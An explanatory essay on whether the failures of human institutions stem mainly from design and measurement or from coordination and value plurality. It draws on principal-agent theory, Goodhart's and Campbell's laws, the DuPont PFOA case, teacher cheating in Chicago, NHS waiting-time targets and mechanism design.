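# Are the alignment problems of human institutions mainly technical, or mainly problems of coordination and value plurality?

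## What it means for an institution to be misaligned

An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and enforcement that structures how people deal with one another, such as a firm, court, market, school system or state. People create institutions, or at least tolerate them, to get some result, and quite often they don't get it. Schools drill pupils for an exam and neglect the subject, and rival states spend more on arms every year and become less safe as a result. Institutional misalignment is a persistent gap between what an institution brings about and what the people it exists to serve value. A single wrongful conviction is therefore a mistake rather than evidence of misalignment, but a court system is misaligned if it convicts innocent people year after year for well-known reasons.

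Writers disagree about the usual cause of institutional misalignment. Some blame design, saying that officials measure the wrong thing, lack knowledge they need or write poor rules. Others say that good designs are often available, but that people cannot act together or do not want the same things. Much of this disagreement is about words, so a few terms need defining first.

### Rules, incentives and equilibria

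The best-known short definition of institutions is the economist Douglass North's, "the rules of the game". The philosophers Hindriks and Guala (2014) argue in *Institutions, rules, and equilibria* that this definition is incomplete, because many rules on paper have no effect. For example, a French law of 1799 against women wearing trousers was still on the books in 2010, long after anyone had tried to apply it. In many North American states the official speed limit is 65 miles per hour, but many drivers go as fast as 75.

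Hindriks and Guala explain the speeding by incentives, meaning whatever makes one choice more attractive to a person than another. The police gain little from stopping a driver at 67, so they reserve their fines for clear violations. Drivers know this and stay below 75. The result is an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

On this account, an institution is a rule in equilibrium, one that people have reason to follow given that others follow it. In the model, two people could use the same piece of land. If both use it, they fight and get nothing. If only one uses it, the user gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both stay away, each gets 1. Suppose they follow the rule that whoever came first may use the land. Neither gains by breaking it, and if each comes first about half the time, each gets 1.5 on average.

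However, an equilibrium need not be good. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Mutual cheating is therefore an equilibrium, even though both players would prefer that neither cheat, so a bad result can last for decades without anyone wanting it.

Sociologists use "institution" to mean more than a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* follows them and describes a structure of interlocking roles, each with its tasks, together with an informal culture that may conflict with the official rules. The social theorist Jon Elster holds that formal sanctions such as punishment are essential to an institution, but the encyclopedia entry gives a good counterexample, a long-standing system of exchange between societies that have no common law. "Enforcement" here therefore covers disapproval and lost business as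 well as fines.

### Aligned with whom?

When economists describe delegation, the principal is the party whose aims the arrangement should serve, and the agent is the party that acts on the principal's behalf. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies these terms to artificial intelligence, but its starting examples are human: employers and employees, shareholders and managers, citizens and their representatives. It also repeats a result from economics that if principal and agent have the same information, the principal can in theory write a contract that makes even an agent with quite different aims do what she wants. A difference between their aims is therefore not enough to cause trouble. But when several principals have different aims, a contract has no single aim to serve.

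LaCroix therefore insists that anyone who calls a system aligned must say for whom. The same holds for a company, whose managers might answer to its owners, to its members, such as its staff, or to everyone its actions affect. A decision at DuPont, the American chemical company, shows why it matters whom managers answer to. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reconstructs the decision from internal documents that came out in litigation. For decades DuPont used PFOA, a toxic chemical that does not break down in nature and builds up in the blood, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1984 the company learned that PFOA had reached the drinking water of nearby communities. Its executives could stop using the chemical, keep using it but install an incinerator to cut emissions, or carry on as before. They chose to carry on, and production more than doubled.

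The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in all at 1984 values. Shapira and Zingales estimate health costs of at least $369 million. Their figure is deliberately low, since it counts only six diseases among 70,000 people in the nearest water districts and leaves out environmental damage. The decision not to build the incinerator was plainly bad for everyone affected, taken together.

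The decision was probably good for DuPont's shareholders. The company eventually faced legal costs of over $1 billion, but nearly all of that fell due two or three decades later, and at 1984 interest rates it was worth only about $100 million at the time of the decision. Spending $18.8 million to avoid those costs would have been worthwhile for shareholders only if the chance of incurring them was above roughly 19 percent. Shapira and Zingales think the executives had reason to put the chance lower, because DuPont's liability ultimately depended on a series of unlikely developments, including a legal doctrine that West Virginia's highest court had only just adopted. But nobody knows what odds the executives had in mind, and the 19 percent threshold leaves out harm to the company's reputation. A reputational loss as large as the legal costs would halve that threshold.

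By 1984 DuPont had strict exposure limits for its workers and had moved women of child-bearing age out of the PFOA unit, but the memo of the 1984 meeting contains no limit for the surrounding community. The same decision was probably aligned with the owners, partly aligned with the employees and badly misaligned with the neighbours.

If a company exists to serve its owners, and protecting its neighbours is the law's job, then the charge of misalignment applies to the surrounding system of courts and regulators instead of the firm, because that system does exist to serve the neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that structural Marxists and followers of Michel Foucault regard social institutions chiefly as instruments of power. On this more radical view, an outcome like DuPont's is not a malfunction. A charge of misalignment is therefore incomplete until its author names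 the principals.

Naming the people concerned does not give them a common goal. The analysis represents each person's values as a preference ranking, a list of possible outcomes from best to worst. The ranking needs no numbers, since someone can prefer clean water to cheap pans without being able to say by how much. Rankings differ between people, and Arrow's theorem, a result in voting theory, limits how they can be merged into one. Grietzer (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, is wary of the word "alignment" for a related reason. He argues that in debates about AI it lumps together several distinct technical and social problems, and that applying it to institutions suggests that good design means getting everyone to carry out some scheme of values fixed in advance. That warning is fair, so this report uses "misaligned" only for the gap defined above, which leaves open whether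 the people concerned want one thing or many.

### Two senses of "technical"

The phrase "no technical solution" entered this debate from the nuclear arms race. Jerome Wiesner had been President Kennedy's science adviser, and Herbert York had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. In *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban* (1964), they pointed out that American military power had grown steadily since the Second World War while American security had shrunk. In the early 1950s a Soviet attack could have killed millions of Americans; by 1964 the number was nearer 100 million. The Soviet Union was in the same or a worse position. In their professional judgment, this dilemma had no technical solution.

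In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Hardin (1968) adopted the phrase "technical solution" and defined it as a solution that requires a change only in the techniques of the natural sciences and little or no change in human values or morality. His simplest example of a problem without one is winning at noughts and crosses against an opponent who understands the game. His serious example is overpopulation, which he likened to a common pasture that herdsmen overgraze because each keeps the whole gain from an extra animal and bears only a fraction of the damage.

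This narrow sense of "technical" settles the report's question rather too easily, since hardly any institutional failure is technical by Hardin's standard. For example, a discovery in chemistry would not fix a bad electoral law.

But directly after the sentence that Hardin made famous, Wiesner and York say they are optimistic that a solution exists, and they point to test-ban treaties with policing and inspection. Hardin wants laws and taxes that make it cheaper for a factory to treat its waste than to dump it, and he praises the parking meter. His general formula is "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". An economist would call nearly all of these remedies rule design. From here on, "technical" therefore has a wide sense by default. A problem is technical if better knowledge, measurement or rule design would solve it, given that people agree on the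 ends and have to keep the rules.

River pollution is then not a technical problem in the narrow sense, but it may well be one in the wide sense. Two people can agree on every fact about it, including the right tax, and still disagree about whether it is technical because they use the word in different senses. Much of the dispute between the "design" view and its rival is of this kind.

Good design may not be enough, because people may not agree on the ends and nobody may be able to hold them to the rules. Experts can design an inspection scheme for nuclear tests, but no court can force a superpower to honour a treaty. In *The Tragedy of the Commons Revisited*, Beryl Crowe (1969) objected that Hardin's solution assumes that people have or can develop a common standard for weighing goods, that they can agree on coercion and make it work, and that administrators will go on protecting the commons.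 Crowe believed that all three assumptions were failing in the United States. His evidence for a general collapse of common values is impressionistic and relies heavily on the television and campus unrest of the time. His account of regulators is more convincing. Public outcry creates an agency, the public loses interest, and the organised interests that the agency should restrain gradually take it over.

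Value plurality is the fact that informed people rank ends differently. Value pluralism is the philosophical claim that there are several ultimate values and no common scale for comparing them. Hardin shifts from one to the other within a few lines. He observes that one person wants wilderness and another wants ski lodges for thousands, which is plurality, and then remarks that goods are usually said to be incommensurable, which is pluralism. Neither implies the other. A town of pluralists could agree on how much wilderness to keep, and people could still disagree about what the true scale of value was even if a single one existed. Hardin thought that people weigh such goods all the time in practice and need only an acceptable system of weights. Crowe answered that people can compromise on interests but not on values. Plurality is the more pressing difficulty for anyone designing an institution,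 because a planning committee has to decide about the ski lodges whether or not a common scale is ever found.

### A removal test

A thought experiment helps to sort cases. It is a working device for the present question and has no standing as an established method. Take some institutional failure and imagine three changes, one at a time:

- Perfect know-how: everyone concerned knows the facts and knows which rules would work best.
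- Enforceable promises: any bargain that people strike will hold, because somebody can compel them to keep it.
- A shared ranking of ends: everyone puts the possible outcomes for the group in the same order, though each would still like a larger share.

The next step is to identify which change would end the failure. If know-how would end it, the problem is technical in the wide sense. If a shared ranking of values would, the obstacle is value plurality. If enforceable promises would, the problem is either a coordination failure or a commitment problem. In a coordination failure, all parties would prefer to leave the present outcome together, but none can leave by itself. In a commitment problem, a bargain that would benefit both sides fails because one side could later break its promise and nobody could stop it.

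DuPont is a useful test case. The company had a remedy, since the 1984 memo gives the price of the incinerator. People outside the company lacked knowledge of the danger, and Shapira and Zingales regard this imbalance of information as the core of the case. If neighbours and regulators had known what the executives knew, the chance of a legal bill would have been far above 19 percent, and by Shapira and Zingales's figures polluting would no longer have been profitable. Enforceable promises alone would have done nothing. The incinerator would have spared the neighbours harm worth many times its price, but people do not bargain over a danger they have never heard of. A shared ranking of values would also have changed little. The care that DuPont took over its own workers suggests that its managers took illness seriously; the issue was who would bear it. The failure was therefore technical in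 the wide sense, but not in Hardin's.

That verdict holds only up to a point, because it doesn't explain why the law left the knowledge in the company's hands. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont helped to shape, exempted chemicals already in use from the rules for new ones and relied on manufacturers to report evidence against their own products. A stricter law would have been better for the country and worse for the manufacturers. This is a distributive conflict, in which a reform would raise the total gain but make a group with the power to block it worse off. Such a conflict fits neither "technical" nor "coordination or values", because the blocking group may understand the reform, prefers the present outcome, and may even concede that the reform is better overall. The test covers it, under enforceable promises, only where the winners can make a binding promise to compensate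 the losers.

The test can mislead when each of two obstacles is enough on its own to keep a failure going, because removing only one changes nothing. Suppose that two towns on a river do not know which of their discharges kills the fish, and that no court could enforce a pact between them. If they found out which discharges were responsible, they still could not trust each other to keep a pact, and if they had only the court, they would not know what the pact should require. Tested one at a time, neither obstacle seems to matter, so the changes have to be tried in pairs as well. Where only a pair works, it makes no sense to ask which of the two obstacles was the main cause.

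### What "mainly" can mean

Even if every case were classified, the question of whether institutional problems are mainly technical could be read in more than one way. "Mainly" may refer to the most frequent cause or the most harmful one, and the two can easily differ. Badly drawn forms in a thousand offices do less harm than one arms race of the sort that Wiesner and York described. Finding the most frequent cause would require counting failures across many institutions, while a few very large cases may determine which cause is most harmful.

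The third meaning is the cause whose removal would now help most. This depends on what people can change and how difficult or expensive the change would be, so a large obstacle that nobody can remove may rank below a smaller one that a better law would remove. It also changes over time. In 1984 the most useful thing anyone could have done about PFOA in West Virginia was to tell the neighbours. They have now known for years, and the remaining question is who will pay for any future clean-up. DuPont has complicated that question by spinning off the division that used the chemical.

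## Badly measured goals

The people who run an institution can rarely reward the result it exists to produce, because nobody has a good measure of how sound an education is or how well a hospital is run. They reward a measurable proxy instead, and quite often they get the proxy without the result. The management scholar Steven Kerr described this pattern in his 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B".

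Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, repeats several examples from companies. At Heinz, an American food company, division managers received a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year. Managers kept earnings rising steadily by shifting shipment dates and paying in advance for services they had not yet received, at some cost to the company. Sears, a department store chain, paid its car-repair mechanics according to the profit on the repairs customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs, and California officials prepared to close the repair shops throughout the state. Sears abolished the scheme in 1992.

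Two "laws" from the 1970s describe the pattern in general terms. The economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser to the Bank of England, proposed one in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy: a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it to control events. For example, central bankers might notice that the quantity of money has long moved in step with interest rates, then find that the link breaks when they use it to set policy. The more familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase.

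Campbell's law, which the psychologist Donald Campbell set out in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), holds that the more officials use a social statistic to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to falsify it and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to track. Police statistics show both effects. Some American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. One way to falsify the rate was to leave complaints off the books until an officer had solved them. The pressure also distorted justice, because a burglar caught in the act could earn a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, on whom Campbell relied, believed that many of these confessions were false.

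Campbell admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal. His most telling example compares Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. People there trusted the census but distrusted the vote counts, even though vote counting had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any. Campbell thought this was because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census to decide anything.

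### Why a bonus can drain effort

Neither law explains why people who are willing to do good work would stop when they are offered a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave the standard explanation in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Earlier models of pay treated a job as a single task, so stronger incentives meant more work. Holmstrom and Milgrom modeled an agent with several tasks, or one task with several aspects, and asked how pay for one affects the others.

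Their leading example is a teacher who divides her time between basic skills, which a standardised test measures, and curiosity and creative thinking, which it does not. In the simplest version, how demanding she finds the work depends only on her total hours, so she spends them on whichever task earns her more. If she gets even a small bonus for test scores and nothing for leading discussions, she will move all her discussion time into drilling.

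The argument depends on a second assumption, that people do some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom suppose that a worker enjoys the job up to a certain number of hours and needs extra pay only to work longer. Within those hours she does not mind how she divides her time, so on a fixed wage she is willing to divide it as her employer asks, but a bonus on one task gives her a reason to favor that task.

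Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the point for a builder who renovates a house. The owner wants the job finished on time, which is easy to measure, and also wants care and good advice, which are not. Suppose the job is worthless if done without any care. Any reward for speed then makes the builder attend only to speed and leaves the owner with nothing of value, so the best contract is a flat fee. This holds even if the builder does not mind risk, whereas economists had usually explained weak incentives by workers' dislike of uncertain pay. They think the result explains why home-renovation contracts rarely reward punctuality, although delays are common and unpleasant, while similar clauses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede another explanation for home renovation, that homeowners keep changing the design, which would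 void a deadline anyway.

Tasks are not always perfect rivals, and a more general formula allows for that. The best rate of pay for the measured task is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the principal of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. The fraction comes from the agent's costs and gives the amount of unmeasured effort the agent drops for each unit added to the measured task. The formula is therefore the direct gain minus the value of the work that the bonus displaces. If it is zero or below, the principal should not pay for the measured task at all, even if she values it and can measure it perfectly. But the fraction can also be negative. If drilling the basics makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, a bonus for test scores raises both, and the best bonus is larger. Opponents of test-based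 pay are therefore relying on the factual claim that the two kinds of teaching compete.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also use their model to suggest that employers put easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and the rest into another with weak ones. In a school, different teachers would handle basic skills and higher-order thinking. They also suggest that employers can restrict what employees do with their time instead of paying them to use it well. Fast food offers some support for the wider theory. Chains such as McDonald's and Burger King own about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchise the others. A franchisee keeps at least 90 percent of sales, while the manager of an almost identical company-owned restaurant typically gets no explicit incentive. The franchisee also owns the long-term value of the business, so a strong reward for today's sales is less likely to make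 him neglect it.

### The price of a distorted measure

The harm a bad measure does depends on how far it diverges from the goal. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, described every performance measure by its distortion and the risk it adds to the agent's pay. Gibbons works through a version that leaves out risk and assumes the agent has no private information about her own costs. Private information of that sort calls for other tools, such as auctions.

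The agent chooses an amount of effort for each of two tasks, written a = (a₁, a₂). The remaining parts of the model are as follows:

- The value to the principal is f·a, which means f₁a₁ + f₂a₂. The vector f lists how much each task is worth.
- The measure is g·a, or g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. The vector g lists how much each task moves the measure.
- Effort costs the agent ½|a|², or ½(a₁² + a₂²), so each further unit costs more than the last.
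- The agent receives b for each unit of the measure, plus a fixed salary that affects only how the two parties share the gains.

One more unit of effort on the first task earns the agent bg₁ and costs her a₁, so she stops where a₁ = bg₁. The same reasoning gives a₂ = bg₂, and together a = bg. The pay rate b therefore affects only how hard she works. The direction of her effort depends entirely on g, so a larger bonus cannot turn it towards f.

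The total surplus is the value of the work minus the cost of the effort. With a = bg, this equals b(f·g) − ½b²|g|², which is highest at b = f·g / |g|², where it equals ½(f·g)² / |g|². If the principal could order the right effort directly, she would choose a = f and the surplus would be ½|f|². Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, divides the first surplus by the second and obtains cos²θ, where θ is the angle between f and g. The share of the possible surplus achieved therefore falls from 1 when the measure points exactly towards the goal to 0 when it is at right angles to it.

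Suppose both tasks matter equally but the measure registers only the first, so f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0). The angle is 45 degrees and the share is one half. The calculation for several pay rates shows why a principal unhappy with the result should not simply raise the bonus.

| Pay per unit of the measure | Effort on each task | Value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
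| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.375 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Principal orders effort directly | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

At a rate of 2 the measure looks twice as good as at a rate of 1, and the whole gain has gone.

A measure can also be distorted by counting tasks that have no value. If only the first task has value but both raise the measure, as when the second task is falsifying records, then f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). The agent spends half her effort on the useless task, and the share is again one half.

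The cosine rule assumes that work on one task makes the other neither easier nor harder, which rules out the interaction that drives Holmstrom and Milgrom's result. Budde analyzes the case without this assumption. With the same f and g as in the second example, but with tasks that make each other easier, the share rises from one half to three quarters. To judge a measure, a principal therefore has to know how the tasks affect each other as well as how the measure is defined.

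Gibbons also draws from Baker's work the lesson that a measure can be closely correlated with the goal and still be a bad basis for pay. A company's yearly earnings and its share price rise and fall together with the business cycle. But a manager whose pay depends on earnings will neglect investments that pay off later, which the share price reflects and this year's earnings do not. A measure is a good basis for pay when the actions that raise it also serve the goal. This gives Goodhart's law a mechanism, because a correlation observed before anyone was paid on a measure contains little information about what people will do to raise it afterwards.

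### Test scores in Chicago

American schools have raised the stakes of testing considerably. *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, mentions merit pay of up to $25,000 for teachers in Californian schools with large gains in test scores. It also mentions other states where whole school staffs had to reapply for their jobs after years of very poor results. The crudest way to respond to such incentives is to change pupils' answers.

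*Rotten Apples*, by Jacob and Levitt, estimates that a teacher or administrator cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms in the Chicago public schools each year. Jacob and Levitt looked for classrooms that had both an unexpected jump in test scores and suspicious patterns in the answers across the class. Cheating also appeared to respond strongly to fairly small changes in incentives, and they warn especially against schemes with a sharp cut-off between success and failure.

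The method might mistake unusually good teachers for cheats. To test this, Jacob and Levitt used their algorithm in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002) to choose more than 100 classrooms, which the school system retested in the spring of 2002. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms they had marked in advance as likely cheats, which is much better evidence than a suspicious pattern in old data.

The estimate of 4 to 5 percent is a lower bound on one extreme form of gaming. The method found no sign of serious cheating in the great majority of classrooms, although their teachers faced similar pressure. It cannot show how many of those teachers replaced discussion with drill, the main concern of the multitask model, because that leaves no trace on an answer sheet. The harm to pupils is also uncertain. *Do the Cheated Ever Prosper?* finds some evidence that pupils whose middle-school results had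 been inflated were more likely than similar pupils to leave high school early.

### Waiting lists in England

English hospitals are a more favourable case. The National Health Service (NHS) offers free care and rations it by waiting. Around 2000, the average wait for a hip replacement was 244 days, according to *You Don't Always Get What You Want* (OHE, 2016), a seminar report from the Office of Health Economics, a British research body. The government then set a maximum wait for planned hospital care and lowered it in steps, which the report lists as 18 months in 2000, 15 in 2002, 12 in 2003, nine in 2004, six in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008. Managers whose hospitals missed the target were more likely to lose their jobs.

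In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) compared this system of "targets and terror" with Soviet planning, which also did well at first. They argued that the system assumes that the measured part of a service can stand for the whole, and that measurement errors and gaming do not matter. Holmstrom and Milgrom's work makes both assumptions look doubtful. But waiting times fell more than they would have without the targets.

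The evidence for this comes from a comparison with Scotland, which had the same kind of health service but did not adopt the policy. *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) compared the change in waits in the two countries over the same period, to exclude anything that affected both alike. According to figures in the OHE seminar report, the policy reduced the proportion of English patients waiting more than six months by about six or seven percentage points. That proportion came down to the Scottish level, but England had started from a worse position, so some of the catching-up might have happened without the targets.

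The University of Bristol's *Do Waiting time targets work?* reports that shorter waits, which were not the policy's focus, fell along with long ones, so hospitals evidently did not meet the target by treating the longest waiters first and making everyone else wait longer. A follow-up study also found no loss of quality as measured by deaths and readmissions.

That last finding is weaker than it looks. In *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, Bevan and Hood sort health statistics into three groups. A few, including waiting times, work like dials and can be read directly. A larger group, including death rates, are "tin openers", which suggest where to look but often give false alarms or miss real trouble. For the largest group, which covers much of clinical quality, there are no usable data. So although a study of deaths can rule out a disaster, it cannot show that patients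 received the same care as before. They add that when a hospital reports meeting its target, neither the government nor the public can tell real success from gaming.

*Performance targets*, a web page on the subject, takes an obvious example of gaming from Bevan and Hood's article. By 2005 every patient was supposed to be able to see a family doctor within two working days. Many doctors met the target by refusing to book appointments more than two or three days ahead, so their patients could not arrange a visit for the following week. The same page describes Hood's "ratchet effect", in which managers hold performance below what they could achieve so that next year's target will be easier to meet. Targets that tighten almost every year, as the English ones did, encourage managers to do this.

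Even so, the hospital targets are evidence against reading Campbell's law to mean that targets always do more harm than good. Patients dislike waiting in itself, so shorter waits were part of the goal as well as a sign of it, and in Baker's terms the angle between f and g was probably small. Propper and colleagues give another possible reason in *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (2010), which is that targets may work where people broadly agree that performance has to improve.

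### What a contract leaves out

Gibbons explains why we can't avoid the harm from distorted measures by measuring everything. A formal contract has to state in advance what will count, in terms that a court could later verify. Some outcomes are too expensive to describe beforehand, and the two parties can see others but can't prove them to a judge. Economists call contracts with such gaps incomplete, and nearly all contracts are. Information about what people value is also lost as it passes from users to firms and markets.

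Employers fill the gaps in their measures with judgement. At Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer well known for paying by the piece, about half of a worker's pay is a bonus that depends on the supervisor's opinion of qualities such as his cooperation and dependability. Courts cannot enforce such a bonus because they cannot check the opinion, so the worker has to trust that the company values its reputation too much to cheat him. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy show in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* that informal promises become impossible to sustain when objective measures are nearly perfect, because a firm that breaks its word loses little by falling back on a good formula. Improving a measure can therefore remove the judgement that was correcting its remaining faults. The measurement problem is then partly a commitment problem, and enforceable promises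 would help as much as better figures.

Another remedy is to choose managers whose own preferences offset the bias towards what is easily measured. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) argues that a good incentive contract has to put more weight on what a firm measures well, which constantly biases managers towards it. It also argues that higher pay for the badly measured activity would only encourage gaming. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) models a manager who divides a fixed budget between two goals, such as profit and scientific innovation. If innovation is harder to measure, the owners may do best to hire someone who cares about it more than they do. This result is theoretical, and it requires owners to recognise such a person when hiring.

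Some evidence suggests that firms handle these problems sensibly when they can. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) examined the contracts of car-dealership managers and found that dealerships seem to base the main bonus on the best available measure, judged by risk, distortion and openness to manipulation, and to use other measures to restore the balance between tasks. Where a job is narrow and easy to check, a simple proxy may be enough. Gibbons cites a firm that fits car windscreens, where output rose after it replaced salaries with piece rates.

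### When the principals want different things

All of these models start from a single f, which somebody has to supply. Suppose an institution serves two groups, one with f = (1, 0) and the other with f = (0, 1). A measure at angle θ to the first group's goal achieves a share of cos²θ for that group and at most sin²θ for the other, after subtracting the whole cost of effort from each group's benefit. Since cos²θ and sin²θ add up to one at every angle, better measurement can't change their sum. A measure that serves one group fully does nothing for the other, and g = (1, 1) gives each half.

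Part of this conflict is only about who pays. Each group regards effort on the other's task as waste, but if each paid for its own task, the agent could do both. The conflict is harder to resolve when the agent cannot do both, as in a school where some parents want examination results, others want curiosity, and the day has a fixed number of hours. It is harder still when the goals are directly opposed, as with Hardin's wilderness and ski lodges. A designer can still build a good measure for any weighted sum of the two goals. But the weights have to come from outside the design account of misalignment, because a more accurate test or a better contract will not produce them.

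Even with this limit, the design account still covers many failures, because they persist where people agree on the ends. If everyone involved in Chicago's schools had ranked the possible outcomes for pupils the same way, some teachers would still have wanted the bonus or feared for their jobs, and could still have altered the test answers. A cheap and reliable way of detecting altered answers would have stopped them. Under the removal test, these cases are therefore technical in the wide sense.

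Campbell's account of a scheme in Texarkana, in the southern United States, shows that such a failure may have little to do with a difference in values. The schools hired contractors to give extra teaching to children who were behind and paid them according to each pupil's gain on an achievement test. An outside evaluator found that the contractors had taught the answers to questions that were going to be on the final test. The contractors replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test and that they had delivered it, but most people thought it was a scandal.

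## Designing rules when people hold private information

An employer can sometimes pay for a better measure when the current one is too crude, but it is much harder to measure what people want. A town council deciding whether to build a footbridge needs to know how much it is worth to each resident, and only the residents know. If they expect to pay in proportion to their answers, they will understate its value and hope their neighbours cover the cost. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson conjectured that no system could supply the right amount of a public good, meaning something people can enjoy whether or not they pay, because everyone gains by pretending to want it less than they do.

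Samuelson was too pessimistic. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules that would lead self-interested people to produce it. Its researchers have since found rules that make an honest answer the most profitable one. These rules are the design view's best examples, because they work without requiring people to be public-spirited or to want the same things. But the same researchers have proved that some outcomes can't be achieved under any rules.

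### Hurwicz's question

*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) traces mechanism design to an argument about socialism. Economists in the early twentieth century could show that free markets allocate goods well under certain conditions, but not that a planned economy would do worse, because their theory covered only prices. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that economists should compare institutions by how well they communicate knowledge scattered among many people.

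Leonid Hurwicz turned this idea into mathematics. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), he defined a mechanism as a system in which people send messages and a fixed rule converts the messages into an outcome. Sealed-bid auctions and elections are both mechanisms in this sense. In 1972 he also asked why anyone would send a truthful message. Economists usually treat institutions as given, but in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) proposed treating them as unknowns, so that the economist states the result she wants and solves for the rules.

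A mechanism is incentive compatible if each person does best by being honest when the others are honest too. In the stricter version that Hurwicz used in 1972, honesty must be best whatever the others do. If people also take actions that nobody can observe, the mechanism must give them reason to act as the plan requires. The teacher and the builder in Holmstrom and Milgrom's work are examples of this problem of hidden action, while the residents in the footbridge example have hidden knowledge.

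The revelation principle, which several economists discovered independently in the 1970s, makes it possible to prove that no set of rules can achieve a given result, even though the possible rules are endless. Suppose that in some auction, people who value the item at 100 always find it best to bid 70. Now suppose a trustworthy mediator asks everyone for their true value and bids on their behalf, submitting 70 for anyone who reports 100. Nobody gains by lying to the mediator, because a lie would only lead to a bid that the person had already decided against. Any result that a set of rules achieves in equilibrium can therefore also be achieved by a scheme in which people report honestly. To prove that a result is impossible, it is enough to show that no such scheme achieves it.

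The principle has a gap because honesty may be only one of several equilibria. A double auction, in which buyers and sellers both name prices, has infinitely many equilibria when there is one buyer and one seller. These range from the best attainable result to no gain at all. Eric Maskin, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize with Hurwicz and Myerson, worked out when a designer can make every equilibrium a good one.

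### A tax that makes honesty pay

Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 found the rules that Samuelson had thought impossible. Suppose the footbridge costs 90 and three residents would split the cost equally. The council asks each resident for their net gain, which is the bridge's value to them minus their share of 30, and builds if the answers add up to more than zero. A resident whose answer changes the decision pays a tax equal to what the others lose from the change.

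| Resident | Value of the bridge | Net gain after paying 30 | Net gain of the other two | Tax | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 20 | −15 | 15 | +5 |
| Second | 40 | 10 | −5 | 5 | +5 |
| Third | 5 | −25 | 30 | 0 | −25 |

The net gains add up to 5, so the council builds the bridge. Without the first resident, the total would have been −15 and the council would not have built it, so she pays 15. By the same reasoning, the second pays 5. The third resident's answer doesn't change the decision, so he pays no tax.

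Telling the truth is best for each resident whatever the others say, because the size of a resident's tax depends only on the others' answers. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy. If the first resident gives any answer above 15, she gets the bridge and owes the same tax of 15. If she answers below 15, she loses the bridge and the 5 she would have gained. The third resident could block the project by claiming a loss of more than 30, but he would then owe a tax of 30 to avoid a loss of 25. The proof assumes that how much people would pay for the bridge does not depend on how rich they are.

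The scheme's flaw is that the tax collects 20, while the bridge is worth only 5 more than it costs. If the council threw the tax money away, the residents would together be 15 worse off than if nobody had proposed a bridge.

Handing the 20 back in equal shares gives residents a reason to misreport what the bridge is worth to them. Suppose the first resident says 16 instead of 20. The council still builds, and her own tax is still 15. But the second resident's tax rises from 5 to 9, which raises the total to be shared to 24 and the first resident's refund from 6.67 to 8. The second resident has the same reason to say 6 instead of 10. If both do it, the total comes to −3 and the council abandons a bridge that was worth building.

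The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the simplest version, which has no equal shares. Each resident pays the cost of the project minus the value that the others have reported. The payments in the example are 45, 35 and 0, which gives each resident a net gain of 5 but leaves the council 10 short. This version therefore collects too little, while the version with equal shares collects too much. Both are also open to collusion. If the first two residents in the table agree to claim a gain of 30 each, neither claim alone changes the decision, so neither resident pays any tax.

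The more serious difficulty is that the third resident ends up 25 worse off, and nobody who knew that in advance would consent to it. The council cannot pay people whatever they say they will lose, since he could then claim a loss of 29. In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet solved the budget problem by accepting a slightly weaker guarantee, that honesty is best on average if the others are honest. The payments in their scheme balance exactly, but some people would still rather stay out once they know their own position, so taking part has to be compulsory.

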